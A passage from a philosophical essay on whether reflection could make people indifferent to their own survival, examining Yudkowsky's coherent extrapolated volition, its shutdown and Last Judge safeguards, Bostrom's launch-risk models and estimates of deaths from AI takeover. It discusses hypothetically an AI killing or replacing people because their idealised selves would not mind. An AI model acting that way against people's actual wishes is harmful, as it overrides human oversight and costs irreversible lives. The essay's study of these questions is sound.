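As psychologists use the term, someone can accept death and still very much want not to die soon. *Health Professionals' Views on Euthanasia* quotes Klug and Sinha's definition of accepting death as "being relatively comfortable with one's awareness of personal mortality". The Death Attitude Profile–Revised, a questionnaire by Wong and colleagues, distinguishes accepting death as a plain fact, welcoming it as the way to a better afterlife, and welcoming it as an escape from a painful life. Someone could score high on all three without having thought about whether her own life matters more to her than a stranger's.

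The difference would show in what people do. The woman of forty might get an illness that a year of hard treatment would probably cure. If she is merely calm, she sleeps well the night before, accepts the treatment and is glad when it works. If she has become less concerned to live, she might accept a month of treatment but not a year, and still take a close interest in her sister's new job and in who will look after the garden. If she is depressed, she may refuse treatment too, but she has probably also stopped answering her sister's calls.

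Depression is the easiest of these to confuse with wisdom, because a depressed person can sincerely say she has realised her wish to live was unfounded. Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 patients for *Desire for Death in the Terminally Ill* (1995). Nearly half had wished at some time that death would come soon, but only 17 had a serious and persistent desire to die. Ten of those 17 (59 per cent) met the criteria for a depressive disorder, compared with about 8 per cent of the other patients. The researchers could interview six of the 17 again two weeks later, and in four the desire had weakened.

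The remaining seven patients are a reason for caution in the other direction. They wanted to die but were not diagnosably depressed, and some may have reasonably judged that they had had enough. But that would be a judgement about a few painful weeks, which is very different from thinking that forty healthy years would not be worth wanting.

Depression does not explain the ayahuasca veterans' attitudes. They scored 4.0 on a 63-point depression scale, against 4.7 for the non-users, both very low. These scores are weaker evidence because David and colleagues had excluded anyone with an active psychiatric illness, but other evidence also suggests that practitioners are not tired of life. Das, Fransen and Oliver (2024), in *Beyond the denial of death*, report that meditating on death makes people feel more connected and value life more. Someone who values life more might cling to it less, but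 she would have, if anything, a better reason to want to live another year.

None of these studies asked meditators, ayahuasca users or Sufis what they would give up to stay alive. The claim that such practices weaken the wish to live is so far based on evidence about fear of death.

### Reflection or a change of person?

Some people may lose the wish to live through a practice such as meditation. Suppose the forty-year-old woman meditates for ten years, isn't depressed, expects no afterlife, and finds that she doesn't mind whether she lives. Nobody argued her into this, and whether it counts as reflection depends on what happened to her during those years.

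By paying close attention, she might discover that what she had called a horror of death was mostly a tightness in her chest, followed by memories of the hospital she stayed in at six. By the standard of Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, losing that horror would be an improvement. But she would have learned about her fear, which doesn't change what another forty years of life would contain.

Her experiences of losing the sense of self are harder to assess. On Lewis's account, she needs full imaginative acquaintance with what she is evaluating. She may learn from these experiences that consciousness can continue without the feeling of being someone, which could help her imagine living without a sense of self. But she was alive and conscious throughout, so they could not acquaint her with being dead, when she would have no consciousness at all.

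If she had taken ayahuasca instead, she might have come home convinced that her mind would outlive her body. David and colleagues mention the worry that psychedelics could cause "epistemic harm" by leaving people with false beliefs. They also quote Letheby, who asks what an atheist who fears death and loves the truth should do. They answer that such a person could lose the fear and remain a materialist, since beliefs about an afterlife did not explain the veterans' calm. They may be right, but most of their veterans see death as a passage, and it would be better to study people who don't. If the woman's calm depends on a false belief in an afterlife, any procedure that gives her full information will take the calm away.

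The case for treating practice as reflection is strongest when the person already accepts an argument for the conclusion. A man who knows that flying is safe may still panic on the runway. A therapist who takes him on twenty short flights gives him no new reason to believe it, but she helps him feel what he already had good reason to think. Meditation could do the same for the woman if she had concluded, before she began, that she had no special reason to care about her life just because it was hers. The practice would then be no more trustworthy than her argument for that conclusion, which she had reached only because she thought about impartiality before she thought about her sister.

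Without a prior argument, the conclusion someone reaches about survival depends mostly on which technique they use. A teacher could have a student contemplate impermanence for an hour every morning, or spend that hour picturing in detail what she hopes to do at seventy. Either exercise, kept up for ten years, might change how much she wants to live. Each would probably feel like insight, but depression sometimes does too, so the feeling doesn't show which exercise to trust.

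She might still have good reasons to begin, such as wanting to be less frightened. But she could reasonably ask to be told beforehand that she might stop caring whether she lived, and could refuse for that reason. Drugs that may alter a patient's deepest beliefs raise a problem of consent that correcting a friend's arithmetic does not. David and colleagues note that researchers already disagree about whether patients can properly consent to taking them.

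## How would coherent extrapolated volition treat the wish to live?

The woman of forty could refuse to take up meditation if she thought it might make her indifferent to her own life. Coherent extrapolated volition would not give her that choice, because an AI would predict what she and everybody else would want after a great deal of learning and growth. It would then look for wishes that the predicted people shared and act on them on behalf of the actual people. If most of the predicted people did not mind whether they lived, the actual people might well be nervous about the AI acting on that indifference.

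### What the AI would predict

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, when it is really in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

Humanity's volition is what people would want under four conditions. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster and better, so someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way. They would be more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition does not include the murder. Finally, they would have grown up farther together. The AI would have to predict how people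 would influence one another, because nobody forms their views in isolation.

Like Sidgwick's and Brandt's accounts, the first two conditions would probably correct the woman's picture of death and leave her wish to live intact. The third could change more, because if she wishes she were less attached to her own life, the AI would predict a woman who is less attached. If the thought of losing that attachment appals her, the same condition would preserve it. Under the fourth, the result depends on whom she grows up farther with, who might be her sister or a generation of monks.

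Yudkowsky adds that the AI should count only the desires a person would want it to count, and should work out which those are before anything else. The woman might want it to leave out her childhood dread of hospitals and any indifference that came from boredom after ten thousand years of simulated thought. To avoid circularity, these standards have to come from her as she is now, at least at first, and the extrapolation starts from what he calls the "foothills of your current self".

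Yudkowsky also writes that the procedure takes account of the wishes of the billions of people now alive, including their wish to live. The procedure therefore starts with that wish but might not preserve it, though he seems to have expected that it would. He describes ageing and dying as one of the background rules of the present world, and says it is the exact opposite of the rule he would prefer.

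He doesn't offer CEV as a theory of what is good for each person, either. If he disagreed with the result, he would feel no obligation to change his mind, because a CEV "has no moral authority". Elsewhere, however, he says he would call an answer right if he himself would give it under the four conditions. The two remarks are compatible, since humanity's combined wish might differ from his own. But they don't support the argument that present deaths would be no loss well enough, because someone making it could apply the second remark only to one person at a time and could not appeal to anything that humanity's extrapolated wishes had in common.

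### Spread, muddle and distance

Some predictions about what people would want are much better than others. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of what can go wrong with these predictions, and he expected to replace the measures with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability, as when the woman's volition about survival depends on whether she thinks first about her sister or about the impartial principle. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she longs for serenity whenever she is attached to life and wants her attachment back whenever she is serene. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a wish at short distance. One at medium distance would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and one at long distance would be incomprehensible to her. A reasoned indifference to survival is probably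 at medium distance for most people, and an indifference that came from an indescribable experience would be further off.

If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI must leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Path dependence in people's attitudes to survival is therefore less dangerous here than it might seem, because the AI should do nothing about those attitudes.

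Yudkowsky also thinks the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" In his view, spread, muddle and distance should weaken a command from people's future selves much faster than they weaken a warning, and an AI generally needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody now could follow. An AI should probably not encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake because of this, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

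Giving more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its commands usually favours the wish to live. The view that present people should make way for better ones would count as a command, so it would carry less weight than a warning from a distant self who would be horrified by a massacre. But a warning could also work against the wish to live. If distant selves regarded a thousand-year life as a terrible mistake, their warning might stop the AI from curing old age, and people who badly wanted the cure would die without it.

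A person's immediate decision also counts for something, although a future self who would predictably be horrified by it may override it. The woman has decided that she wants to live. Her idealised self may not care whether she survives, but then it would have no reason to be horrified that she is still alive. It could override her decision only if it objected to her living on.

None of these rules is firm. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused designing a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants, including what should replace that procedure, with designing a pleasant world to live in afterwards. He moved his rules about agreement and influence to the second project, and would allow them in the starting procedure only if they did not make it too hard for people to adopt better rules. He left both versions in the published paper and said he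 might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### A hundred extrapolated people

Suppose the AI predicts what a hundred people would want under the four conditions: 70 would not mind whether they themselves lived, 25 would strongly want to live, and 5 would want their own lives to end. The 70 have no preference, so they cannot be added to the 5 to make a majority in favor of dying.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they care more, and it falls as more people actively disagree. The 70 indifferent people do neither. He gives no formula, but a crude score illustrates this. If a strong wish counts for 10 and indifference for 0, opposition to a plan to kill everyone would total 25 × 10 = 250. The five want only to die themselves, but even if they wanted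 everyone to die, support for the plan would total 50.

The plan would fail even without the 25. If all hundred people were indifferent, nobody would support or oppose killing them, because agreeing that something doesn't matter is different from wanting it to happen. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI may find that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense, and says that the programmers must not force it to produce an answer anyway.

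However, indifference gives the AI no reason to save people. If an asteroid were approaching, the 70 who are indifferent to their own survival would not support deflecting it for their own sakes. The 25 who want to live would, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent a disaster than to steer everyone into a particular future. If long reflection has made the 70 impartial and not just numb, they would probably support deflecting it too, for other people's sakes. Each of the 70 would then have the support of the other 69, and each of the 25 would have the support of all 70. Yudkowsky expects goodwill to add up like this. He contrasts enemies, whose hatreds cancel out, with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone and so wanted compatible things.

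The case changes if the 70 actively want new people to replace them, perhaps because they have become convinced total utilitarians and think the replacements would have slightly better lives. The table uses the same scores as before, counts a mild wish as 1, and leaves out the five who want to die.

| What the 70 want | Support for replacing everyone | Opposition | Result under the 2004 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
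| Nothing either way | 0 | 250 | No replacement |
| Everyone replaced, mildly | 70 | 250 | No replacement |
| Everyone replaced, strongly | 700 | 250 | Unclear |
| Only themselves replaced, strongly | 0 | 250 | The 25 stay; the 70 may not |

The second row resembles an example in the essay, in which a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity could counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. In the third row, the majority's preference is neither minor nor muddled. The 25 still have some protection, because coherence should be easier to counter than to create and because replacing everybody is a very specific future. But Yudkowsky gives no figure for how much opposition is enough. The protection became weaker after he demoted the rules, because he wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely, and such a majority might rewrite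 the rules that protected the 25.

He calls it "a real possibility" that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one group and 20 per cent another, the larger group would vote to take away the smaller one's say. He expects that people would eventually adopt a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one into the starting procedure. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would be a way of taking over the world.

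One of his reassurances depends on people caring about their own survival, which the 70 no longer do. He argues that even a selfish majority would not vote to throw itself into everlasting hell, so rules that applied to everybody would have some minimum standard that also protected the minority. But a majority with no concern for its own survival would have no selfish reason to vote against a rule that killed everyone. The prediction about reflection therefore threatens the 25 more than the 70, because the 25 would lose the protection that the majority's self-interest had incidentally given them.

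Yudkowsky rejects giving each individual their own wish as a starting point, because nobody could reverse it. He argues that a collective procedure can decide to hand its power to individuals, but separate individuals could not redesign the rules for everybody. He also worries that infants' individual wishes, extrapolated without regard to anybody else's, might never lead them to become human adults. In the fourth row of the table, an individual procedure would protect the 25 completely and do nothing for the 70. Each of the 70 may badly want to live now, but the AI predicts that their idealised self would ask for a replacement. Only the weight of their present decision, the distance of the predicted wish and other people's attachment to them would count against that request.

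### Could anyone stop it?

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to replace itself with something else or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against acting on extrapolated wishes. He also wanted it to look for outcomes that people would come to regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

This would work well against a future in which people lived on and hated it. It is less useful against their deaths, because dead people can't regret anything, and the 70 who want replacements would not regret the decision beforehand. The escape hatch also relies on the same predictions as the plan it is meant to stop, so an AI that wrongly predicts that people would welcome replacement will also fail to predict their objections.

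As a second safeguard, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky allows the judge or the programmers to switch the AI off before it is irrevocably set in motion, but not to keep adjusting it until they like the predicted outcome. If the first procedure fails, he would let them try perhaps three procedures in all. He was not certain that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he thought one would be hard to set up safely.

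The judge might struggle to tell a bad future from a good one, because a good one would shock him too. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and is sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people now. One of his examples is that everyone might be uploaded whether they liked it or not. If the judge learned that no one now alive would survive, he might dismiss his horror as a prejudice of his time.

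He would have good reason not to, because people whom the AI had killed could not change their minds, whereas a visitor from 1800 could do so after a few years in 2000. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where humanity has yet to decide, and he objects to a starting procedure that has already taken irreversible steps. He says this about the rules for collective decisions, but it applies at least as well to killing the people who would make those decisions. If the 70 are right that they should make way for others, they can still do so in a century.

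In an online discussion, someone asked what people should do if humanity's coherent extrapolated volition were everyone's death. Another participant answered, a little uncertainly, that people should presumably go along with it, but strongly expected that everyone's death would not turn out to be right. This participant really feared a different outcome, in which an AI ignores human morality altogether and kills everyone as a side effect.

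The answer is consistent, but it leaves out the possibility that the AI has made a mistake. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a designer believes one in ten extrapolations is faulty. He expects 5 per cent of the faulty extrapolations and 0.1 per cent of the sound ones to end in a wish for everybody's death. Out of 10,000 extrapolations, 50 of the 1,000 faulty ones and 9 of the 9,000 sound ones would end in that wish. If the AI then reported that humanity wanted to die, the chance that the extrapolation was faulty would be 50 in 59, or about 85 per cent. The more strongly someone expects that people would not want to die, the more they should suspect an error if the AI reports that they would.

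Another problem is that, to predict what the woman would think after centuries of reflection, the AI might simulate her in such detail that the simulation was itself a person. Turning it off would then end a life, perhaps that of someone who wanted to go on living. Yudkowsky therefore considers requiring that the simulations not be sentient, but he worries that this could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from getting started. A model that felt nothing might be particularly bad at predicting how someone would feel about dying.

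Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares CEV with an apparently simpler instruction, to do whatever is morally right. Designers who chose this instruction would not have to decide how much agreement to require or how easily a majority could overrule a minority, but they would have to trust that the moral truth, if there is one, was acceptable to them. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires turning all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, and suggests that people might reasonably prefer to keep a small part, such as the Milky Way, for themselves. The wish to live has some influence under CEV because people have it, whereas under the other instruction it would matter only if it were morally important, and 25 people who strongly wanted to live could not block a plan by objecting to it.

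### Counting deaths and counting years

Writers on AI have since made more limited use of hypothetical wishes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* does not count an upload as a death if the person would be fine with it on reflection. The essay estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Its definition of death could make a real difference to these figures, because an AI that cared only slightly about people might choose to upload them. Keeping people alive only as uploads might take around a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, while preserving the Earth might take closer to a billionth.

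The essay is stricter about people ceasing to exist. It does not count this as extinction if humans who could have continued make an informed decision to cease, but they must actually make that decision. The exception would not cover an AI that killed the 70 because their idealised selves would not have minded, since the 70 themselves had decided nothing. The stricter standard is easy to defend, because a person who wakes up as an upload can at least find out whether the prediction about her was right, and a person who has been killed cannot.

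Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, does not ask what people would want after long reflection. He adds up the years that existing people can expect to live. In his simplest model they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided that it does not kill them. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

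(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and says in the discussion of the paper that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

If reflection made people care only a tenth as much about each year of their lives, both sides of the inequality would shrink by the same factor, and the limit would still be 97 per cent. A uniform loss of concern therefore makes no difference to this calculation unless people stop caring entirely. Bostrom's later models take some account of people's attitudes. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so he includes versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He bases these versions on people's current preferences and does not try to idealise them.

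One reader asked whether CEV was much the same as the approach in Bostrom's paper, since CEV also consults only existing people and considers animals or future generations only if existing people care about them. Another replied that the paper counts people's experiences, not their preferences. If a parent would give up years of her own life for her children's future, CEV would include that preference, but a simple total of her years would miss it. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, though he thought it might still deserve a place in a more complicated view.

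Another reader tested how much these other preferences could matter. In one of Bostrom's examples, the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and safety research reduces it by 10 per cent a year. People who only want to maximise their own life expectancy should wait eight months before launching, and can then expect to live about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they should wait about 11 years. On the model's assumptions, the extra delay reduces the risk from about 19 per cent to about 6, but roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die of other causes before the launch.

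If reflection made people care less about living for a thousand years and more about those who came after them, as the prediction suggests it might, they would have reason to be more careful with a technology that could kill everyone. This counts against using reflective indifference to justify gambling with people's lives. Greater caution would mean more deaths from old age in the meantime, but those same people would presumably mind that less.

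### Doing the reflection for real

Yudkowsky now puts less emphasis on coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom describes him and Nate Soares as arguing in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for a global ban on advanced AI, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The delay would postpone the question of what such a system should want and give people time to think about it themselves.

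*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, doubts that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and care a good deal about status but seldom admit it. They are also easily misled by plausible philosophical arguments. Knowing more and thinking faster might not fix these faults, and faster thinking can lead people into error sooner. Yudkowsky's third condition, that people be more like the people they wish they were, is supposed to help, but it depends on their wishing to be better in the right ways. A man who is proud of following every argument to its conclusion may wish to be even more like that, and an AI that granted his wish might predict that he would argue himself out of wanting to live.

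One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares extrapolating values to extending a trend line far beyond the data. A teenager who is sure she wants to be a doctor may study for ten years and find that she hates it. Similarly, humanity might conclude that it valued happiness above everything and fill the universe with it, but the people who would have recognised the mistake would no longer exist. The reader suggests not pursuing any set of values too hard, and perhaps distrusting any future values that nearly everyone alive in 2026 would hate. That would give the past the veto that Yudkowsky hesitated over, and the reader acknowledges that earlier civilisations with the same policy might have made wives obey their husbands for ever.

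Another reader objects, much as Carlsmith might, that people make up their values about very unfamiliar situations as they go along. An AI could predict what the woman of forty would say after a particular course of reflection, but the AI would have chosen that course.

The philosopher Toby Ord also replied to the essay. His book *The Precipice* proposed a Long Reflection, in which humanity first makes itself reasonably safe from catastrophe and then takes its time deciding what to do next. He sees the Long Self-Correction as part of the same project and thinks it should happen before anyone builds superintelligence. He is optimistic because of some three thousand years of messy moral progress, and would ideally allow thousands of years more.

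Actual people would do this reflecting, so humanity would have to survive, but no particular person would. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine improved a great deal, everyone now alive would be dead long before Ord's reflection ended. The woman of forty would never learn what it concluded about her wish to live. CEV could give her an answer within her lifetime, but only by having an AI predict the results of thinking that nobody had done.

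## If the idealised self is indifferent, does the actual person's death matter less?

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that, after centuries of reflection, the woman of forty would not care whether she lived. She has booked a holiday with her sister and very much wants to go. Even if her good depends on her idealised preferences, it doesn't follow that dying on the way to the airport would be no loss to her.

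### Advice from someone who would not mind dying

On the advice model, what counts is what the idealised self would want for the actual woman. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates the model with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who has full information and reasons without error, need not be thirsty himself, but he would want to drink clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.

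Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie and his situation, such as his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus's wish reflects those facts but does not make the drink good. So if the woman's idealised self is indifferent to her own death, we still need to know whether anything about the actual woman would justify indifference to the actual woman's death. The idealised self may have had centuries to finish everything she wanted to do, while the actual woman has yet to take her holiday. And if the idealised self is indifferent only because she has become impartial, she will still want the actual woman to live, as she would want any stranger to.

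Railton admits that the idealised self's advice might not be entirely reliable. After idealisation had changed her so much, she might be unable to set her new desires aside when she imagined being back in her old position. He calls this a measurement problem, because giving people the knowledge they need to judge their interests may change the interests one is trying to measure.

### The conditional fallacy

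Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the mistake of defining something by what would be true under certain conditions when those conditions would change the thing itself. For example, if we defined a dark room as one that would look dark if you switched on the light, hardly any room would count as dark. Shope found the mistake in several theories of knowledge, in John Rawls's definition of "good" and in some ideal-observer theories.

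A simple theory of idealised preference makes it too:

a person has a reason to do something = her idealised self would want to do it

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts, which gives him a reason to look up the times. His fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look, so the formula implies that the actual person has no reason to look either.

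A woman has a reason to wear a seat belt because she wants to grow old with her sister. If long reflection took that wish away, her idealised self might not bother with a seat belt, but that wouldn't mean the actual woman needn't wear one.

One could reply that idealisation is supposed to remove some desires. A man who thinks his petrol is gin wants to drink it. His informed self would not, and nobody believes that he has a reason to drink it just because he still wants to. Perhaps the wish to live is like that. We can use the advice model to tell the two kinds of case apart, because an informed self would advise the drinker to put down the glass and the filmgoer to look up the times. Knowing that the woman's idealised self does not mind dying isn't enough to settle which case she resembles. We would have to know what that self would advise her to do.

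Johnson (1997) rejects the advice model in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*. He defends the example model, on which people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. He thinks it can accommodate Michael Smith's criticisms, and that a theory based on advice gives up the connection between reasons and motivation that it was meant to explain. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies to him and to Sobel that an advisor relies so heavily on the actual person's psychology that the connection remains. If Tubert is right, the woman's wish to live will influence the advice. The example model, if Johnson is right about it, must have some way to preserve the filmgoer's reason to look up the times, and the same method would probably preserve the woman's reason to wear a seat belt.

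### What if she advises death?

Suppose the idealised self considers the actual woman carefully and advises her to die, perhaps because two strangers also need her medicine. But the idealised self would then be recommending a sacrifice, and dying is a sacrifice only if the woman loses something by it.

Sobel (2009) notes that theories of this kind have traditionally allowed some informed desires to have no connection with a person's own good, partly to make room for informed self-sacrifice. He traces the theories to John Stuart Mill's test, in which people who know two options well say which they prefer, leaving moral considerations aside. This is awkward for an argument that starts from moral reflection. If people stopped minding their own deaths because they had come to think morality required it, a theory of well-being would have to disregard that part of their indifference.

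The idealised self might instead advise death for the woman's own sake. According to crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel worried in a 1994 paper that she could do this for a bad reason. Having known a far better existence, she might see an ordinary human life the way most people see life after severe brain damage. She would then be judging the life by how far it fell short of her own rather than by how good it was for the person living it. The man in Nagel's example who becomes like a contented infant has suffered a terrible loss, but it doesn't follow that contented infants would be better off dead.

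In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky traces the problem to how people judge outcomes. They see them as gains or losses from their current position, and typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose the idealised self's life is worth 1,000, the woman's 60 and death 0 (the figures are invented). From the idealised self's position, the woman's life is a drop of 940, which might feel like −1,880 and so look much worse than death at 0. But death is a drop of 1,000 from the same position and should feel like −2,000, so a consistent comparison still favours the woman's life. The idealised self goes wrong only if she measures the woman's life against her own but doesn't do the same for death. Yudkowsky proposes that the procedure convert these judgements of gain and loss into judgements of how good each outcome is, so that the idealised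 self no longer sees the woman's situation as a huge loss.

Another commenter thinks the idealised self would recommend raising the woman to its own level rather than killing her. That is sensible if possible, but the woman may have to choose between dying now and living forty ordinary years. The essay proposes a parliament in which many differently extrapolated versions of a person vote, but concedes that this may not solve the problem, because most members might look down on ordinary life.

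The advice to die could sometimes be right. If the idealised self foresaw that an undiagnosed illness would make the woman's next forty years agonising, her advice would rest on a fact about the woman's life, just as Lonnie-Plus's advice rests on the fact that Lonnie is dehydrated. The woman might well agree once she knew about the illness.

### A good that leaves her cold

Rosati also objects that people may not care what their idealised selves want for them. In an example from the BEARS review, a tactless person's informed self feels how much her remarks hurt her friends. If the actual person lacks empathy, this may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. The reviewer replies that whether ordinary people would care is an empirical question. Many probably would, at least enough to ask for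 an explanation, and a woman who learned that a wiser version of herself wanted her to die would surely want one.

Railton thought that whatever is good for a person must be connected to what he would find compelling, "at least if he were rational and aware". A view without this connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo quotes the passage in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* and asks what exactly it requires.

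The requirement protects the woman less than one might hope. If nothing about death attracts her, it rules out some claims that death would be good for her, but it does not imply that everything she finds attractive is good for her. The clause about being rational and aware also makes the idealised self relevant again. If the woman would find nothing compelling about her own survival once she was fully rational and aware, survival seems not to meet the requirement.

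Fanciullo's reading avoids this problem. On his view, a person needs some positive feeling in connection with a good for it to benefit her, but she doesn't have to value the good itself. He imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing and reading but never values these experiences. Her life still seems to go better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. If he is right, even the idealised self's own death could be bad for her, because she might still enjoy things like eating and reading while attaching no value to her survival.

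Some philosophers doubt that there is any such requirement. Sarch (2010) finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for a related view succeeds. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow people to be alienated from their own well-being. If things can be good for people whatever their attitudes, death might be good for a woman who dreads it, but living might also be good for a woman who wouldn't care about it on reflection. Predicting her indifference would then tell us little about what is good for her.

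### Saving someone who wants to die

The best case for deferring to an idealised self comes from the widely accepted practice of stopping people from killing themselves in a crisis. Suppose a man whose wife has just left him climbs over the railing of a bridge. A passer-by pulls him back against his will, and a year later he is grateful. The passer-by seems to have put what he would want in a better state of mind above what he wanted at the time. If a wiser self can overrule a wish to die, one might think it can also overrule a wish to live.

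But the man's later self is very glad to be alive, while a woman who had become indifferent would not be glad to have been killed. Even a small doubt therefore matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the prediction is wrong and that another forty years would matter to her on reflection as much as they do now. Killing her would then deprive her of an expected 0.05 × 40 = 2 years that she would want, without benefiting her.

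Killing her would also be irreversible, whereas the man on the bridge can still end his life next year. Irreversibility is a good reason for caution when someone might be mistaken, but it is not a separate reason to think her death bad, because a permanent loss is no worse than a temporary one if nothing of value is lost. And if her idealised self strongly wanted her to die, we would have to weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of ignoring that wish.

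The passer-by also acts without the man's consent, so lack of consent alone doesn't distinguish the cases. They differ because the man in his crisis may be unable to decide. If a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, doctors in many countries must let her die, even if they are sure she would later be glad to have had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes reconstructing what a patient would have decided as a way to respect the autonomy of someone who cannot currently decide. The woman of forty can decide, and the possibility of becoming wiser doesn't make her incompetent, since everyone could be wiser.

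### Satisfying a wish and replacing it

Being grateful afterwards also proves less than it seems to. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that removes a happy person's love of his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and gives him a desire that is easier to satisfy. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a version in which he abandons them all to read about science. He ends up more satisfied over his whole life and does not want to go back. If more satisfaction is always better for a person, forcing him to take the pill would do him a favour. Rawls objected that people who would give up any attachment for greater satisfaction were "bare persons".

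The essay argues that if Arneson prefers to keep his attachments, the pill would be worse for him. Others can be right to disagree with him if he overlooks attitudes he has or will have. But if he never takes the pill, he will never have the attitudes that favour it, so it is hard to see why he should care about them. By the same reasoning, the woman can ignore the indifference she would reach after centuries of thought if she will never do that thinking.

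Applied strictly, though, this test would rule out the passer-by's rescue. If nobody pulls the man back, he won't live to be glad, so his gratitude also depends on what the passer-by does. A defence of the rescue has to appeal to what he already cares about. He probably still loves his daughter, and until last week he wanted to live. The rescue serves those older wishes, which his distress has hidden from him. The woman's wish to live, unlike his wish to die, is not a sudden departure from her other wishes, many of which depend on it.

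Suppose her wish to live has a strength of 50. Someone gives her a pill that replaces it with a wish to die of strength 70, and then kills her. A theory that adds up satisfied preferences counts this as a gain of 20. The essay prefers a preference-affecting view, which holds that it is good to satisfy people's preferences but not to create satisfied ones. On this view, she has lost 50 and gained nothing. The essay describes killing people and replacing them with happier ones as a more extreme form of the same manipulation.

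A drawback of this view is that it gives no reason to create happy people for their own sake. It may also make it hard to explain why a child benefits from acquiring a love of music that she doesn't yet want. On a mixed view, newly created satisfactions could count only if the gain was large enough, and a gain of 20 might be too small. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for his sake. But then, as the essay points out, we would seem to have no reason to prevent the accident.

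### When patients change their minds

Someone with dementia may want the opposite of what she wanted when she could reason well. Ronald Dworkin described Margo, a patient with serious dementia who seemed happy. Suppose Margo, while well, had asked not to be given life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, but now asks for the treatment. Bioethicists have traditionally followed the earlier wish, because she was competent when she formed it.

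In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans about such a reversal. Each participant imagined a stranger, their best friend or themselves getting Alzheimer's disease in their seventies and then developing an illness that would kill them without treatment. In each scenario, the patient now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted when well.

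| Patient | Followed a present wish for treatment | Followed a present wish to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Participant | 59% | 54% |

Most people sided with the present patient, especially if the patient wanted treatment. They were also more likely to do so if they thought the patient was still their "true self", meaning who they are deep down. In an earlier study by Earp and colleagues, the vast majority of participants who thought this set aside the patient's earlier instructions.

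These participants evidently didn't think that better reasoning alone gives one self authority over another, though they gave their own competent selves somewhat more authority than they gave other people's. One could similarly think that the woman may choose to follow her reflective self's advice but nobody else may impose it on her.

However, Toomey and colleagues described the patients who wanted treatment as happy and those who refused it as depressed. Participants may therefore have been responding to how well the patient's life was going as well as to what the patient wanted. The earlier wish also belonged to someone who had really lived and made a decision, and the woman's idealised self has done neither.

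*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* argues that it is best for Rupina, a dementia patient, to go on living. It claims that we never have a reason to do something for a person's sake merely because it would improve her life as a whole. So even if an idealised self looked back over Rupina's life and judged that it would have a better shape if it ended at forty, this would be no reason to end it.

### Why killing her would be wrong

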